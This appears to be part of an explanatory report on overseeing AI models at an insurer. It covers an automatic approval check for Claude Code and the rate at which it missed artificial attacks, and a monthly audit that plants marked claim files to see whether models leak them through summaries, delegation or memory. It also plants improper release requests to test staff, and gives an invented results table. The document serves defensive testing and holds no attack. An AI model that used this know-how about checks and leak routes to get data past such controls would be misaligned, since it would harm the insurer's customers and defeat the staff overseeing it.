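Anthropic published these results to justify making the automatic check the default. The testers weren't working on their own projects, where they might have been more careful, and the post doesn't report how many harmless commands the check blocked in the experiment. In a separate test, the check missed 7% of artificial attacks, some of which its developers had already used to improve it. But artificial conditions alone can't easily explain why the testers' attention fell during a session, and I expect claims handlers to behave similarly.

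When Claude Code presents a whole plan instead of a single command, users reject it 39% of the time. Many of these rejections may be about style or convenience, not safety, but they show that people engage with a plan. The insurer should therefore ask for one decision about a whole task where it can.

### A monthly check

The insurer can test its arrangements in six steps:

1. **Count the labels.** Find out what share of the objects that models used this month had a label. Then have someone relabel a random sample without seeing the existing labels, and count how many were too high or too low.
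2. **Send marked items along forbidden paths.** A marked item could be an invented claim file with a made-up name and a strange injury. Try to get it to A, to C and to an outside address, directly and through summaries, delegation and stored memory. Search for both the name and the injury, since a model may reword the file. Send other items along permitted paths, because a system that blocks everything would otherwise get a perfect score.
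3. **Switch a model off.** Confirm that the router makes requests wait or sends them to a model with suitable labels.
4. **Count the releases.** Include every lowered secrecy label, every raised integrity label and every standing exemption. Mix in some improper requests, as Anthropic did, and make sure that approving one releases nothing.
5. **Count the refused tasks**, and compare them with attempts to reach outside AI services from office computers. Fewer refusals may mean that the labels have improved or that staff have stopped using the approved system.
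6. **Record every model's version**, and repeat the relevant tests after a change. Anthropic's comparison of its tool with OpenAI's used versions from 17 July 2026. By the time the results came out on 7 August, OpenAI had released an update that could change them.

Step 2 covers only the paths someone has thought of. A security expert at a large company once told Bellovin that its firewalls officially allowed about 500 connections, and that there were probably another 500 that nobody had authorised. The insurer should therefore also compare its list of permitted connections with the traffic on its network.

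### One month at the insurer

These invented figures are for a month with 22 working days:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Objects with a label | 96,400 of 98,000 (98%) |
| Sampled labels that were too high | 31 of 200 |
| Sampled labels that were too low | 0 of 200 |
| Marked items that arrived by a forbidden path | 0 of 240 |
| Marked items that arrived by a permitted path | 60 of 60 |
| Requests sent to an unsuitable model while D was off | 0 of 150 |
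| Genuine release requests that staff approved | 1,145 of 1,180 (97%) |
| Planted improper requests that staff refused | 3 of 20 |
| Tasks refused because no model was suitable | 620 of 41,000 (1.5%) |
| Attempts to reach outside AI services | 38 (41 the month before) |
| Model updates, all retested | 2 |

The 620 refused tasks will cause the most complaints, but refusing a task inconveniences staff without leaking information. Some of the refusals probably come from the 31 labels that were too high, so the owners of those files should review those labels. Attempts to reach outside services haven't risen, so there is no sign yet that refusals are driving staff to use those services.

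The insurer should assign an owner to the 1,600 unlabelled objects. The check found no labels that were too low, but it sampled only 200 objects, so up to 1.5% of labels, or about 1,400 objects, could still be too low. Next month, the insurer should draw a larger sample from files labelled Internal, because A is allowed to read them.

Staff caught only three of the 20 planted requests, which should cause alarm. Even allowing for the small sample, they probably catch fewer than 38% of improper releases. If 2% of the genuine requests, about 24, were improper, staff with a 15% catch rate would have approved about 20 of them. The label-checking software stopped every marked item, but sensitive data may still have left with staff approval. Without the planted requests, the 97% approval rate could have been explained just as well by nearly all the requests being fine as by poor checking.

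The insurer should pause unusual releases and re-examine last month's approvals, starting with those that took only a few seconds. Telling staff to concentrate won't help much when they face about 54 requests a day. If 1,000 of the 1,180 requests fit a fixed policy, like the four approved fields for shoulder claims, ordinary code can check those, leaving about eight a day for a person. An automatic check can screen these eight first, as long as it can only refuse them or pass them on to the person.

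With only 180 genuine requests a month, 20 planted ones would be easy to notice. The insurer could plant five a month instead, but it would then need four months to collect as many results as it has now.
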